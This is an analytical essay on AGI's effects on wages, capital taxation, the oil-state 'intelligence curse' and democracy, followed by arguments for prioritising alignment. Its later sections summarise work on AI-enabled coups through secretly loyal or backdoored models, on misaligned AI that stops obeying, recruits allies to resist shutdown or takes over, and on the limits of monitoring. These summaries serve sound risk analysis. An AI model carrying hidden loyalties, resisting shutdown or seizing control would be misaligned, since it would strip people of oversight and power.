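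But Trammell does not expect this, because the example treats everything machines make as one good that people eventually tire of, whereas advanced AI would speed up the invention of new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would end up spending nearly everything on singers. Instead, other people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales has similarly fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% because companies kept inventing other drinks, not because Coke became plentiful.

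He adds that human services take time to enjoy. An evening at a concert can't be spent on something a machine provides, and as the alternatives improve, even a free concert may not be worth attending. Some people, such as a billionaire who wants to settle other planets, also always want more capital. They would save the most, so in the long run their tastes would determine a growing share of the economy's spending.

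Imas and Trammell both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer's work on US spending. Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas's argument requires. Yet the US labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. This supports Trammell's view of the overall share. Imas concedes that the share may well fall and claims only that it will not reach zero. He points out that relational work, broadly defined, already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

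Computing shows how hard it is to predict when people will want no more of something. Trammell describes Moore's law as the value of computation halving every 18 months, since prices could fall that fast only if extra computing were worth less and less. Yet Patel notes that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more now than it did three years ago, even though much better chips exist. AI created new uses for computing faster than supply grew. The disagreement is largely about whether this will continue, and Imas says economists lack the data to settle it. Nobody has systematically measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in, say, a medical diagnosis in which machines did everything else.

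Even if Imas is right about labour's total share of income, a few stars could take most of it. Trammell points out that a labour share kept high by top entertainers' earnings would do little for typical wages.

### Bottlenecks and the level of wages

Another common objection is that automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If AI does nine-tenths of a lawyer's job, the last tenth limits how much legal work gets done, and people who can do it may earn more. This explains well why very capable AI might not yet have replaced many lawyers, but the argument fails once AI can do the last tenth too. Patel suggests the bottleneck could eventually become a reason not to employ people, because a human who works thousands of times more slowly than the machines around them would slow the whole process.

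Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while arts and crafts may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but no worker can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

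The long-run result may be far off. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income cannot exceed the share of total computing power that human workers supply. He puts the capacity of all computers at about 10^21 operations per second, and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. Computing would have to grow that much before the ceiling on labour's share fell to one half. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and Restrepo's estimate, and at that pace the required growth would take roughly another 25 to 30 years. The wait would be shorter if AI needed much less computing than a brain to do a given job, and longer if it needed more.

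Surprisingly, Restrepo finds that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. To prove this, he imagines sending a group of workers to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before AGI and produce at least as much as they used to earn. If they added less than their old wages to output in the AI economy, sending them away would raise total output, and an efficient economy would already have done so.

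The proof assumes that markets are efficient and competitive, and that human skill and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also needed land or electricity, they would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo thinks this would do limited damage, since AGI should help expand the supply of both. Trammell thinks wages could fall to zero, though he too finds that they rise in the simplest models.

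A higher total does not protect every worker either. In Restrepo's model, automation spreads gradually when computing power is the constraint, so people have time to move to other work. When the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect suddenly, and workers whose last remaining task is automated take an immediate pay cut. Imas gives the example of American telephone operators, whom automation displaced over about twenty years from 1920. They found other work, but mostly at lower pay.

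In earlier work, Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo developed the more hopeful idea that technology also creates new tasks for people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes this in a simulation where the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles between about 40%, if no new tasks appear, and about 60%, if new tasks fully balance the old ones. New tasks have mattered a great deal historically, but they offer less reassurance about AGI, which by definition could do nearly all of them too.

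Albrecht doubts that capital would keep growing fast enough for its owners to receive all income. People build another machine only if it earns enough to cover wear and obsolescence and to compensate them for not spending the money now. Rapid progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year. Capital's share of income would approach 100% only if returns stayed above that level forever, however many machines already existed. Otherwise it might stop at 70% or 80%.

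This is a fair objection to the claim of "forever", since land or energy could eventually run short. It is less persuasive for the period before that, because a robot factory that could copy itself within a year would easily exceed a 33% threshold. Even a capital share of 80% would cut labour's share from about 60% to 20%. Albrecht himself finds a rising capital share plausible.

### Taxing capital

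Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. While democracy lasts, they think redistribution should get easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But collecting the tax would get harder, because higher returns would let capital shift between countries faster. If capital earns 5% a year and investors send all their new investment to a low-tax country, that country will hold twice as much capital as its high-tax rival in around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year. A tax on land and natural resources avoids this problem because they can't be moved, but it could not raise much more than the roughly 5% of income those resources earn.

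Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax would build fewer machines, which would lower wages. A worldwide tax stops people from moving their money abroad but not from spending it instead of investing it. This is a serious problem during a transition, while most people still live on wages. It matters much less once wages are a small part of people's income, although a tax that slows investment would still slow growth.

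*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) finds that consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue if AI displaces labour. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a simple model of an economy driven by capital. They still prefer to redistribute capital, because a consumption tax can even out living standards while leaving ownership, and any power that comes with it, concentrated among a few people.

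It is not clear that governments should act on any of this yet. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyses scenarios for the United States that include a higher capital share, but calls the nature, timing and size of AI's effects highly uncertain.

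### Consumption and competition

Another objection is that inequality should be measured by consumption rather than by income or wealth. A reply to Piketty on Econlib (2014) argued that living standards depend on what people consume, and Decker makes a similar case in *Has Consumption Inequality Increased With Income Inequality?* Most of Mark Zuckerberg's fortune, for example, is Meta stock, and very little of it is spent on his own consumption. In an automated economy the richest people would probably reinvest nearly everything, so consumption could be much more equal than a Gini of 0.95 suggests. Trammell adds that if machines became that productive, interest rates would be high or prices would be falling fast, so even small savings would buy a lot.

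That would help people who have savings, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The reply to Piketty also conceded that inequalities in wealth, income and consumption tend to rise together within a country. And consumption is a poor measure of political influence, which may depend most on unspent money.

Competition might also leave the AI companies with little profit. Imas contrasts electricity, where most of the benefit went to users, with social media, where the platforms kept it. If openly available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, AI could end up more like electricity. Trammell and Patel note that much of the growth railways made possible went to people who could now ship goods cheaply, rather than to the railway companies.

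This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI developers will own everything, but a much weaker reason to expect workers to keep their share. Trammell and Patel's argument does not depend on monopoly profits, because robots and data centres earn an ordinary return in a competitive market too. Competition among developers would help everyone with money to spend by lowering prices, and would pass some of the gains to the owners of chip factories or power stations. An accountant replaced by AI would find goods cheaper but would still have no salary.

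### What the figures for late 2026 show

US employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. In December, the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

Shareholders received only part of the other 50.4%. The rest went to taxes on production, the earnings of the self-employed, and depreciation, an allowance for capital that wears out. Depreciation could matter more as AI spreads. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, and owners can't spend the money their company needs to replace them. Subtracting depreciation from gross domestic income would give a higher labour share.

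| Measure of US labour's share | Figure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | Covers the whole economy but counts none of the self-employed's earnings as pay |
| Official labour share | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | Covers businesses outside farming and adds an estimate for the work of the self-employed |
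| Traditional rule of thumb | about 60% | A long-run average from older data |

The first two measures are at record lows, but economists disagree about the trend. Imas cites research finding that the labour share has not fallen if statisticians keep their accounting methods constant over time. Trammell and Patel put capital's recent share of US business income at up to 44%, but note that its share of income in the whole economy is lower and has changed less.

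Even a real fall in labour's share would not show that AI had replaced anyone, because the share drops whenever profits grow faster than pay. That can happen because of market power, a change in which industries are expanding, or a boom in selling chips and data centres. The decline also began before AI could do much office work. Better evidence that AI was the cause would be a fall in pay and hiring in the occupations whose work AI does best, relative to similar occupations, soon after firms adopted it. In the June discussion, Imas said that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab had looked across the economy and "you really have to squint to see anything". The possible exception was junior software developers, whose employment was still growing but a little below trend.

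Unemployment was 4.0% in November, while payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That rules out mass unemployment so far. But it is weak evidence about the labour share, because people who move from well-paid jobs to worse ones, as the telephone operators did, are not counted as unemployed for long.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count could be too high, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Imas worries that firms may even lay people off to look up to date. The count could also be too low, because it misses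 companies that stop hiring. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI investment may have created more jobs so far than companies say AI has removed. Those construction jobs would last only until the building stopped or robots could do the work.

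## How could workers' lost leverage become concentrated political power?

People who do necessary work can refuse to do it, which gives them some power over whoever needs it done. Train drivers can bring a city to a halt, and soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd. Workers also provide much of governments' tax revenue. If AI did their jobs, these people might still have the vote, but they would have much less power to make a government respect it.

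The argument is that workers' lost leverage could end in rule by a few. Once employers no longer need most workers, strikes would do them little harm. Governments that collect their revenue from AI companies and other owners of capital would have less financial reason to keep everyone else educated and healthy. If armies, police forces and ministries replaced their staff with AI, rulers would need fewer people to obey their orders. The people who control the AI could then do more or less as they like, because they would no longer need the cooperation of anyone who might refuse.

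Only some of these steps require AGI.

| Step | How much automation it needs |
|---|---|
| Work in general loses its value | AGI or something close to it, since people can otherwise move to jobs AI can't do |
| Strikes lose their force | Partial automation, if AI can keep the service running |
| Governments stop depending on taxes on wages | Automation of most paid work |
| Rulers need fewer people to cooperate | Automation of soldiers, police and key officials |
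| Those who control AI face fewer checks | Partial automation, starting with surveillance and office work |

Partial automation can also give some workers more leverage, for the same reason it can raise their pay. The last few engineers running a mostly automated power grid could threaten to black out the country. But a government could buy off twenty engineers far more easily than twenty thousand.

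The steps don't have to happen in this order. A government might automate its police and tax inspectors while most people still have jobs, or keep a human army long after most jobs are gone.

### Why states look after people

Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, made an influential version of the argument in a December 2024 essay, which he later revised as a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*. He gives three reasons why states treat people better than they did a few centuries ago: moral ideas changed with the Enlightenment, economic growth made it affordable to help the poor, and states gained from having free, educated and prosperous citizens.

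AI should make it even more affordable to help people, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. Laine worries that the state would gain little from helping. Industrial countries compete with each other, and those with skilled workers, good scientists and efficient markets tend to win. Feudal rulers got ahead by extracting wealth from illiterate peasants and spending it on wars. After AGI, a state would gain little from either extracting wealth from its people or educating them, and the money could go to data centres instead.

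Laine also expects money to become more powerful. Money is hard to turn into results today because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often care about something other than pay. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. After AGI, anyone who could pay for the computing could run a thousand copies of an engineer as good as the Wrights. Rich families and established companies would then have little to fear from talented outsiders. Laine imagines a society where people have status because an uncle worked at OpenAI, much as aristocrats owed theirs to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth.

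Many readers took the essay as advice about savings, partly because it opened by disputing the idea that money won't matter after AGI. Laine later added a note to correct this. He said he wasn't really interested in whether anyone should save for AGI. By capital he meant factories and data centres as well as money, and his main concern was society's incentives rather than inequality between people. In his view, AI that replaces labour gives institutions less reason to care about humans, while making those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge.

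Laine thinks everyone may well become rich, so that prospect does little to answer his argument. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, the gift would come to about $500,000 for every person on Earth once their wealth had doubled 16 times, which would take eight years if it doubled every six months. People could live very comfortably on such gifts and still have no way to make the billionaires keep giving.

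### Would voters tax the fortunes?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, replied that governments are "pretty likely" to intervene. Voters who put up with large fortunes while capitalism drives economic growth may be less tolerant of immortal, unemployed plutocrats. A tax on these fortunes might not have to be very high. If they earned 25% a year in an economy growing by 20%, a tax of more than a fifth of those returns would gradually shrink the fortunes relative to the economy, even if their owners reinvested everything left after tax.

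Alexander also doubts that the hierarchy would be as fixed as Laine expects. Some of the rich might have very many children and divide their fortunes among them. And if investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would soon have $25 million, while a less thrifty neighbour still had $50,000. The widest gap might then be between people who lived through the boom and people born after it. Alexander admits this is close to science fiction. The argument also concerns wealth more than power, since a person with $25 million would be no better able than anyone else to stop a government that controlled the army.

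Alexander's argument about tax assumes that an elected government will still be able to collect it. He thinks it could if several AI companies hold each other in check, or if the government has powerful AI of its own. Nobody could then assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, and the usual democratic rules would apply.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, agrees that democracy is important, arguing in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) that a permanent underclass is "not tenable" as long as the United States remains democratic. Neither main party has many principled believers in completely free markets, and fear or dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite their voters. He thinks the government would have to act if AI caused most voters economic pain.

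Barak therefore thinks the real danger is losing democracy, and that AI could help cause this well before AGI. The people who wrote the laws limiting government power did not anticipate AI that can identify anonymous people or watch everybody at once. Congress and the courts have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check a president whose officials work at machine speed. An AI tax inspector ordered to go after the government's opponents would not leak the order or resign over it.

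Alexander thinks it could matter enormously whether developers tell their models to obey the company or the US government when the two conflict, and he favours the government. That choice would stop a company from defying an elected government, but it might also give a president the obedient officials that Barak fears.

Even if Alexander and Barak are right about the United States, most people live elsewhere, and Laine puts the share of the world's population in liberal democracies at only about 13%. Voters in a democracy without AI companies, such as Kenya, would have a different problem because their government can't easily tax the profits of a firm in California. Neither reply fully answers Laine, who thinks states became democratic partly because they needed their citizens' work. If he is right, it is risky to assume that democracy will survive once states no longer need that work.

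### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine describe an "intelligence curse", in which powerful actors who build and use general AI lose their incentive to invest in people. They base the idea on the resource curse, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to end up poorer or worse governed than other countries. Governments that live on oil already depend much less than others on what their people earn. They need enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port, but better schools bring in little extra money.

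Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the share that resource-rich states get from oil or mining, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. By their figures, resources provide about 30% of government revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

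These figures also show that the comparison is weak, because where a government gets its money doesn't determine how it treats people. Norway and Congo depend on natural resources to almost the same degree, yet Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world and Congo is one of the five poorest.

Research suggests that the kind of government a country starts with matters. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

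Ross found mixed results for countries that are already democratic. Some studies conclude that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such effect. A smaller group finds that oil may stabilise rich democracies with strong institutions but help break down others.

Sceptics suspect that the link between oil and dictatorship is misleading, because dictators who are short of money might pump more oil, so that dictatorship causes oil production. Ross replies that bad government usually reduces production, because companies avoid investing where it is risky. Rich democracies receive about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do. If anything, lower production under bad governments would make oil's effect on dictatorship look smaller than it is. This answers the objection well, but almost all the evidence still comes from observing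 countries that differ in many other ways.

Ross (2018) acknowledges in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that researchers also disagree about how the curse works, which matters for AI. If oil protects dictators because they don't need to tax their people, revenue from AI might protect them too. If oil protects them because its revenue is easy to hide, published taxes on AI companies might not have the same effect. Oil and gas are the only resources that studies consistently link to less democracy, and the effect seems to have appeared only after the 1970s. Many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies around that time, so the curse may depend on rulers collecting the money directly. Private companies would collect AI revenue first, which might put their executives, rather than ministers, in the position of an oil state's rulers.

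Norway is the standard counterexample. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service and a critical press before anyone found oil there. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good government was enough to save Norway, and they cite research by Masi and Ricciuti that found no harm from oil discoveries in countries that were already fairly democratic. But they stress that few countries have institutions like Norway's. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry, also doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway's approach.

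This warning applies less to the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are. The country was a long-established democracy before any AI money arrived, so the oil evidence gives more reason for hope there than in China, where AI revenue might help the one-party government stay in power.

Some dictators have also looked after their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) argues that threats of rebellion push rulers of oil states to win people over with public services.

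Rulers who don't need people's work may still treat them well for fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last after AGI, because AI surveillance could find rebels early and autonomous drones could defeat them. AI could be worse than oil in this respect, since soldiers paid with oil money might still change sides. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI should keep getting better.

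### Workers' bargaining power and democracy

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people won the vote by using a temporary advantage, the threat of revolution, to gain lasting political power. A rich elite facing a revolt could promise higher wages or help for the poor, but the crowd would have little reason to believe it, because the elite could break its promise once the crowd had gone home. Giving people the vote would be more convincing, since it would let them decide policy in later years too.

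This offers some reassurance about AI, because people who already have the vote don't need to threaten a revolution every time they want something. Democracy might therefore long outlast the bargaining power that produced it. But Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that a rich elite may support a coup if it expects heavy taxes under democracy and little resistance to a coup. AGI could give owners far more to lose and leave workers with fewer ways to resist. It could also make owners so rich that even heavy taxes hardly affected how they lived, which would weaken their motive for a coup.

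The evidence for the theory is mixed. The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found that conflict between elites and the masses over distribution played a part in only a little over half. Workers' pressure is clearly not the only way to get democracy, but it does seem to help. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig studied opposition movements around the world since 1900 and found that those dominated by industrial workers were especially likely to lead to democracy.

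Democracy may be easier to keep than to win. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy had ever collapsed with an income per person higher than Argentina's in 1975, roughly $14,000 in today's money. Turkey may since have become an exception. If wealth protects democracy, AGI should make it safer by making countries richer. But all those rich democracies also needed their workers. Even Norway gets most of its government revenue from sources other than oil. Nobody has observed a rich democracy whose citizens' work had become nearly worthless, so we can't tell from the historical record whether wealth protected these democracies or their workers' leverage did.

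Military technology has affected the balance of power too. Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which argues that competition forces states to adopt whatever social structures new technology makes strongest, whether or not people like living in them. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary people, and power spread more widely. AI weapons might have either effect. Large fleets of autonomous weapons that only a superpower can afford would favour rulers, while cheap drones that anyone can build might favour rebels.

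### Seizing power with AI

*AI-enabled coups*, the 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers people who seize power on purpose, whereas the changes described so far don't require anyone to plan them. It starts from the premise that even dictators need help. A president can't personally collect everyone's taxes or hold every gun, so thousands of people have to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or support a rival. If obedient AI did this work, one person could in principle govern without their cooperation.

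In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described three ways to take over a country. Plotters could take control of the existing armed forces, perhaps through a hidden flaw in military AI. They could build their own armed force. Or an elected leader could remove the checks on their power one by one, with AI's help.

All three have precedents. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies. New technology has often let a smaller force defeat a larger one, as the longbow did for the English at Agincourt. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez came to power and began to dismantle the checks on his rule. There is much less precedent for a group inside a country quickly inventing weapons good enough to overthrow its own government, and here Davidson's argument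 depends heavily on AI speeding up research.

A small group could gain political power by controlling how people use the best AI or how developers build it. Davidson estimates that the computers needed to train a superhuman system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of those computers would have the equivalent of at least a million brilliant people working out how to seize power. Davidson is even more worried about secret loyalties, where a developer might train AI that seems to serve everyone but secretly works for one person. If that AI helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and governments and armies might adopt the later models without anyone noticing it.

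This isn't easy at present because so many people help build each model. Davidson expects that to change when AI can do the research itself, because one senior person could then give the orders without human colleagues to object. He also expects that automating research could turn a developer's small lead into a large one, which might leave a single company with by far the best AI. The danger is much smaller if several developers stay close together, or if every important change to a model needs approval from people who don't answer to the same boss.

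Such a seizure of power depends much more on control of AI than on wealth. An engineer or executive with the right access could give an AI company's models secret instructions without owning any shares, while a pension fund with a 5% stake might have no way to do so. Money helps because data centres have to be paid for, but even a very effective tax on large fortunes would do little to stop such a coup.

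A coup could also come early, because the AI would need to excel at only a few things, such as cyberattack, strategy and weapons design. Davidson thinks AI research may be one of the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because automating it is very profitable and AI companies understand it well.

If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to take over. One reader of the announcement of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power and couldn't easily use people to monitor it.

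### Is economic pressure too slow?

Some critics accept that workers would lose leverage but think this would affect politics too slowly to be the main danger. If people lose control of their governments for reasons other than misalignment, these critics expect the cause to be coups, AI propaganda or lobbying. A coup can be over in days, while states usually change only after years of losing ground to their rivals. They don't, for example, close their schools as soon as educating workers stops being worth the money.

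Laine has replied that the amount of change matters, not the number of years it takes. If AI packs decades of technological progress into a few years, competition between states should speed up too. Long-standing pressure can also take effect suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars forced governments to reorganise for industrial warfare. Governments that can see where competition is heading may also act before it forces them to.

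These points are reasonable, but as the critics replied, most of them apply to coups too. Faster progress and frequent crises would also help anyone planning to seize power. The critics seem to be right about timing, since a coup requires control of a few key systems, while the economic route depends on AI spreading through most of the economy and then on a political response.

Workers' leverage is one of the main defences against a coup. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, but millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and his regime collapsed within days. If AI had been running the power stations, railways and ministries, the strike could not have shut them down. A plotter would need to automate only essential services like these, which could happen long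 before most people lost their jobs.

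## Why do some argue that alignment must come first?

Strikes, elections and wealth taxes all work by putting pressure on people. None of them would restrain an AI system that had its own aims and could manage without human help.

Some people argue that it is pointless to divide up property before AI can be trusted to respect it. Others emphasise that extinction would end every later chance to make the world fairer. Still others argue that fairness can wait because aligned AI could help repair an unfair world afterwards. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

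### Who would enforce property rights?

Zvi Mowshowitz made the argument about property in January 2026 in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel's forecast that full automation would make inequality grow without limit. He agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises. His complaint is that they leave the most doubtful premises unstated:

- the world continues to support human life
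- humans, rather than AI systems, own most of the capital
- humans keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly, even though AI far outthinks them
- everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much of it one person owns

Their proposal to tax capital needs a further premise, that a human government still exists and can actually collect the tax.

Mowshowitz sees little reason to expect any of this once AI can do everything people can. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. A title deed has force because judges, bailiffs and ultimately soldiers act on it. If AI systems did all those jobs, the deed would have value only while they chose to honour it.

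People might lose their property even if AI never used force. Mowshowitz points out that AI systems told to seek the best investment returns would get them, so if the law let AI own capital, AI would end up with nearly all of it. If the law forbade this, AI systems would struggle to trade with each other and the property system might stop working. Some people want to give AI property rights so that it has a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might then respect each other's property but agree to take humans' property, as others have often done to groups with wealth but no power.

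Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, is more optimistic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He expects people to keep their capital by default and to have superhuman AI invest it for them. He argues that if AI systems earned wages, competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers to run more copies. They would then have almost nothing left to save, and governments could tax whatever they did earn at over 50%. One commenter replied that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs and build lasting advantages.

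Davidson assumes that misaligned AI won't sabotage its owners' investments, so his optimism does not really contradict Mowshowitz. An AI fund manager can keep a family rich for centuries only if it keeps working for the family. The argument for putting alignment first seems right on this point, because nobody can count on owning anything in the long run if the AI that manages and protects it might turn against them.

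Even a small group would need aligned AI to stay in control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Nobody would be choosing those minds' values, because nobody currently knows how. An executive who seized all the companies might therefore find that the AI stopped obeying once it no longer had to.

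But alignment would not be enough to make Trammell and Patel's forecast come true. Mowshowitz says he can't see a path to their world even if researchers solved alignment in every sense of the word. People can take away property rights too. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, observes that ownership has not held up well through changes of this size. A president with a perfectly obedient AI army could confiscate every share in the country.

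### Does the first step deserve the most effort?

Alignment might have to succeed before a fair distribution of power is worth anything, but the next researcher might still do more good by working on distribution. Similarly, a surgeon has to save a patient's life before physiotherapy is any use, but a hospital still needs physiotherapists as well as surgeons.

Suppose that a good future requires both aligned AI and widely shared power. If the chance of alignment is 80%, and the chance of widely shared power once AI is aligned is 70%, the chance of a good future is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Increasing either chance by a tenth of its value (from 80% to 88%, or from 70% to 77%) raises the chance of a good future to 61.6%, regardless of which condition has to be met first.

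Alignment can take priority if AI takeover would be worse than rule by a few, as in the earlier two-risk model, where takeover destroyed twice as much of the future's value.

The problem of sharing power comes after alignment, so an AI takeover would waste all the work done on it. But only people who think takeover is close to certain can dismiss the problem for this reason alone.

A wide distribution of power could also help people survive misaligned AI. One commenter on Davidson's notes argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, whose work they depend on. An AI that relied on human electricians and chip engineers would have a similar reason to keep them alive. Full automation would remove this protection, so the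 loss of workers' leverage makes misalignment more dangerous.

Public trust could also matter. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a warning from Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between people. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. The government would presumably find it harder to get the public's help if people already suspected it of using AI to grab power.

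### Only one attempt

The argument from stakes is that people can reverse a concentration of power but not human extinction. A country can overthrow a dictator after fifty years, or break up a monopoly that earlier generations tolerated. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument most forcefully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, it will end up with goals its developers didn't intend, though they don't predict when it will arrive or exactly how it would defeat us. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part, and training gives only rough control over the result. Evolution, for example, favoured people who liked rich food, but nobody could have predicted from this that their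 descendants would want it frozen, as ice cream.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence would best achieve its goals without thriving humans, who use resources it needs and might build a rival. Finally, they argue that it would be able to kill everyone despite any reasonable precautions.

Some who argue that alignment must come first expect that people would solve it with enough attempts, as they solved flight, where some pioneers died and others learned from their mistakes. But engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander cost more than a hundred million dollars, but its makers could in principle pay for another, whereas nobody would be left to try again if an AI killed everyone.

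A plan to watch for signs of failure and switch the system off in time would itself have to work on the first attempt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who reviewed the book, feels that some such plan should make the process more robust, but he wouldn't want to bet on it with stakes this high.

Lawfare's review says that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question could matter a great deal, because if weaker systems cause serious but limited accidents first, people would get some of the practice that Yudkowsky and Soares say they won't have.

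The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that the book barely defends its assumption that nobody can soon build AI smarter than humans without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals. If a company could instead build a superhuman system that only answers questions honestly, much of the danger would come from whoever was asking the questions, which is a problem of concentrated power.

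Adler doesn't share the book's certainty, and he thinks certainty is the wrong standard. He argues that even a 1% or 2% chance that superintelligence kills everyone would be far too high to tolerate if people could reduce it. He is surely right that this would justify a great deal of effort, but it doesn't follow that the effort should take priority over everything else. A 2% chance of losing the whole future is an expected loss of 2% of its value, while a 10% chance of permanent rule by a few that destroyed half of that value would be an expected loss of 5%. High stakes put alignment first only if the probability of extinction is also high enough, or if people could recover from rule by a few.

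Societies can recover from most inequality, but not from a permanent dictatorship. The argument from stakes is therefore very strong against someone who would put next decade's wages ahead of alignment, and much weaker against someone who worries about a regime that nobody could ever remove.

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to restrict research on superintelligence, rather than mainly for more alignment researchers at AI companies. Under the treaty, governments would monitor the most powerful chips and limit the publication of methods that make AI training more efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares hope humanity will eventually build superintelligence, once people know how to set its goals. If governments agreed to such a treaty only after AI could already do most office jobs, employers would presumably keep replacing workers while the research stayed frozen. The treaty would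 protect people from extinction, but they would still argue for decades about who owns the machines.

### Could people repair an unfair world later?

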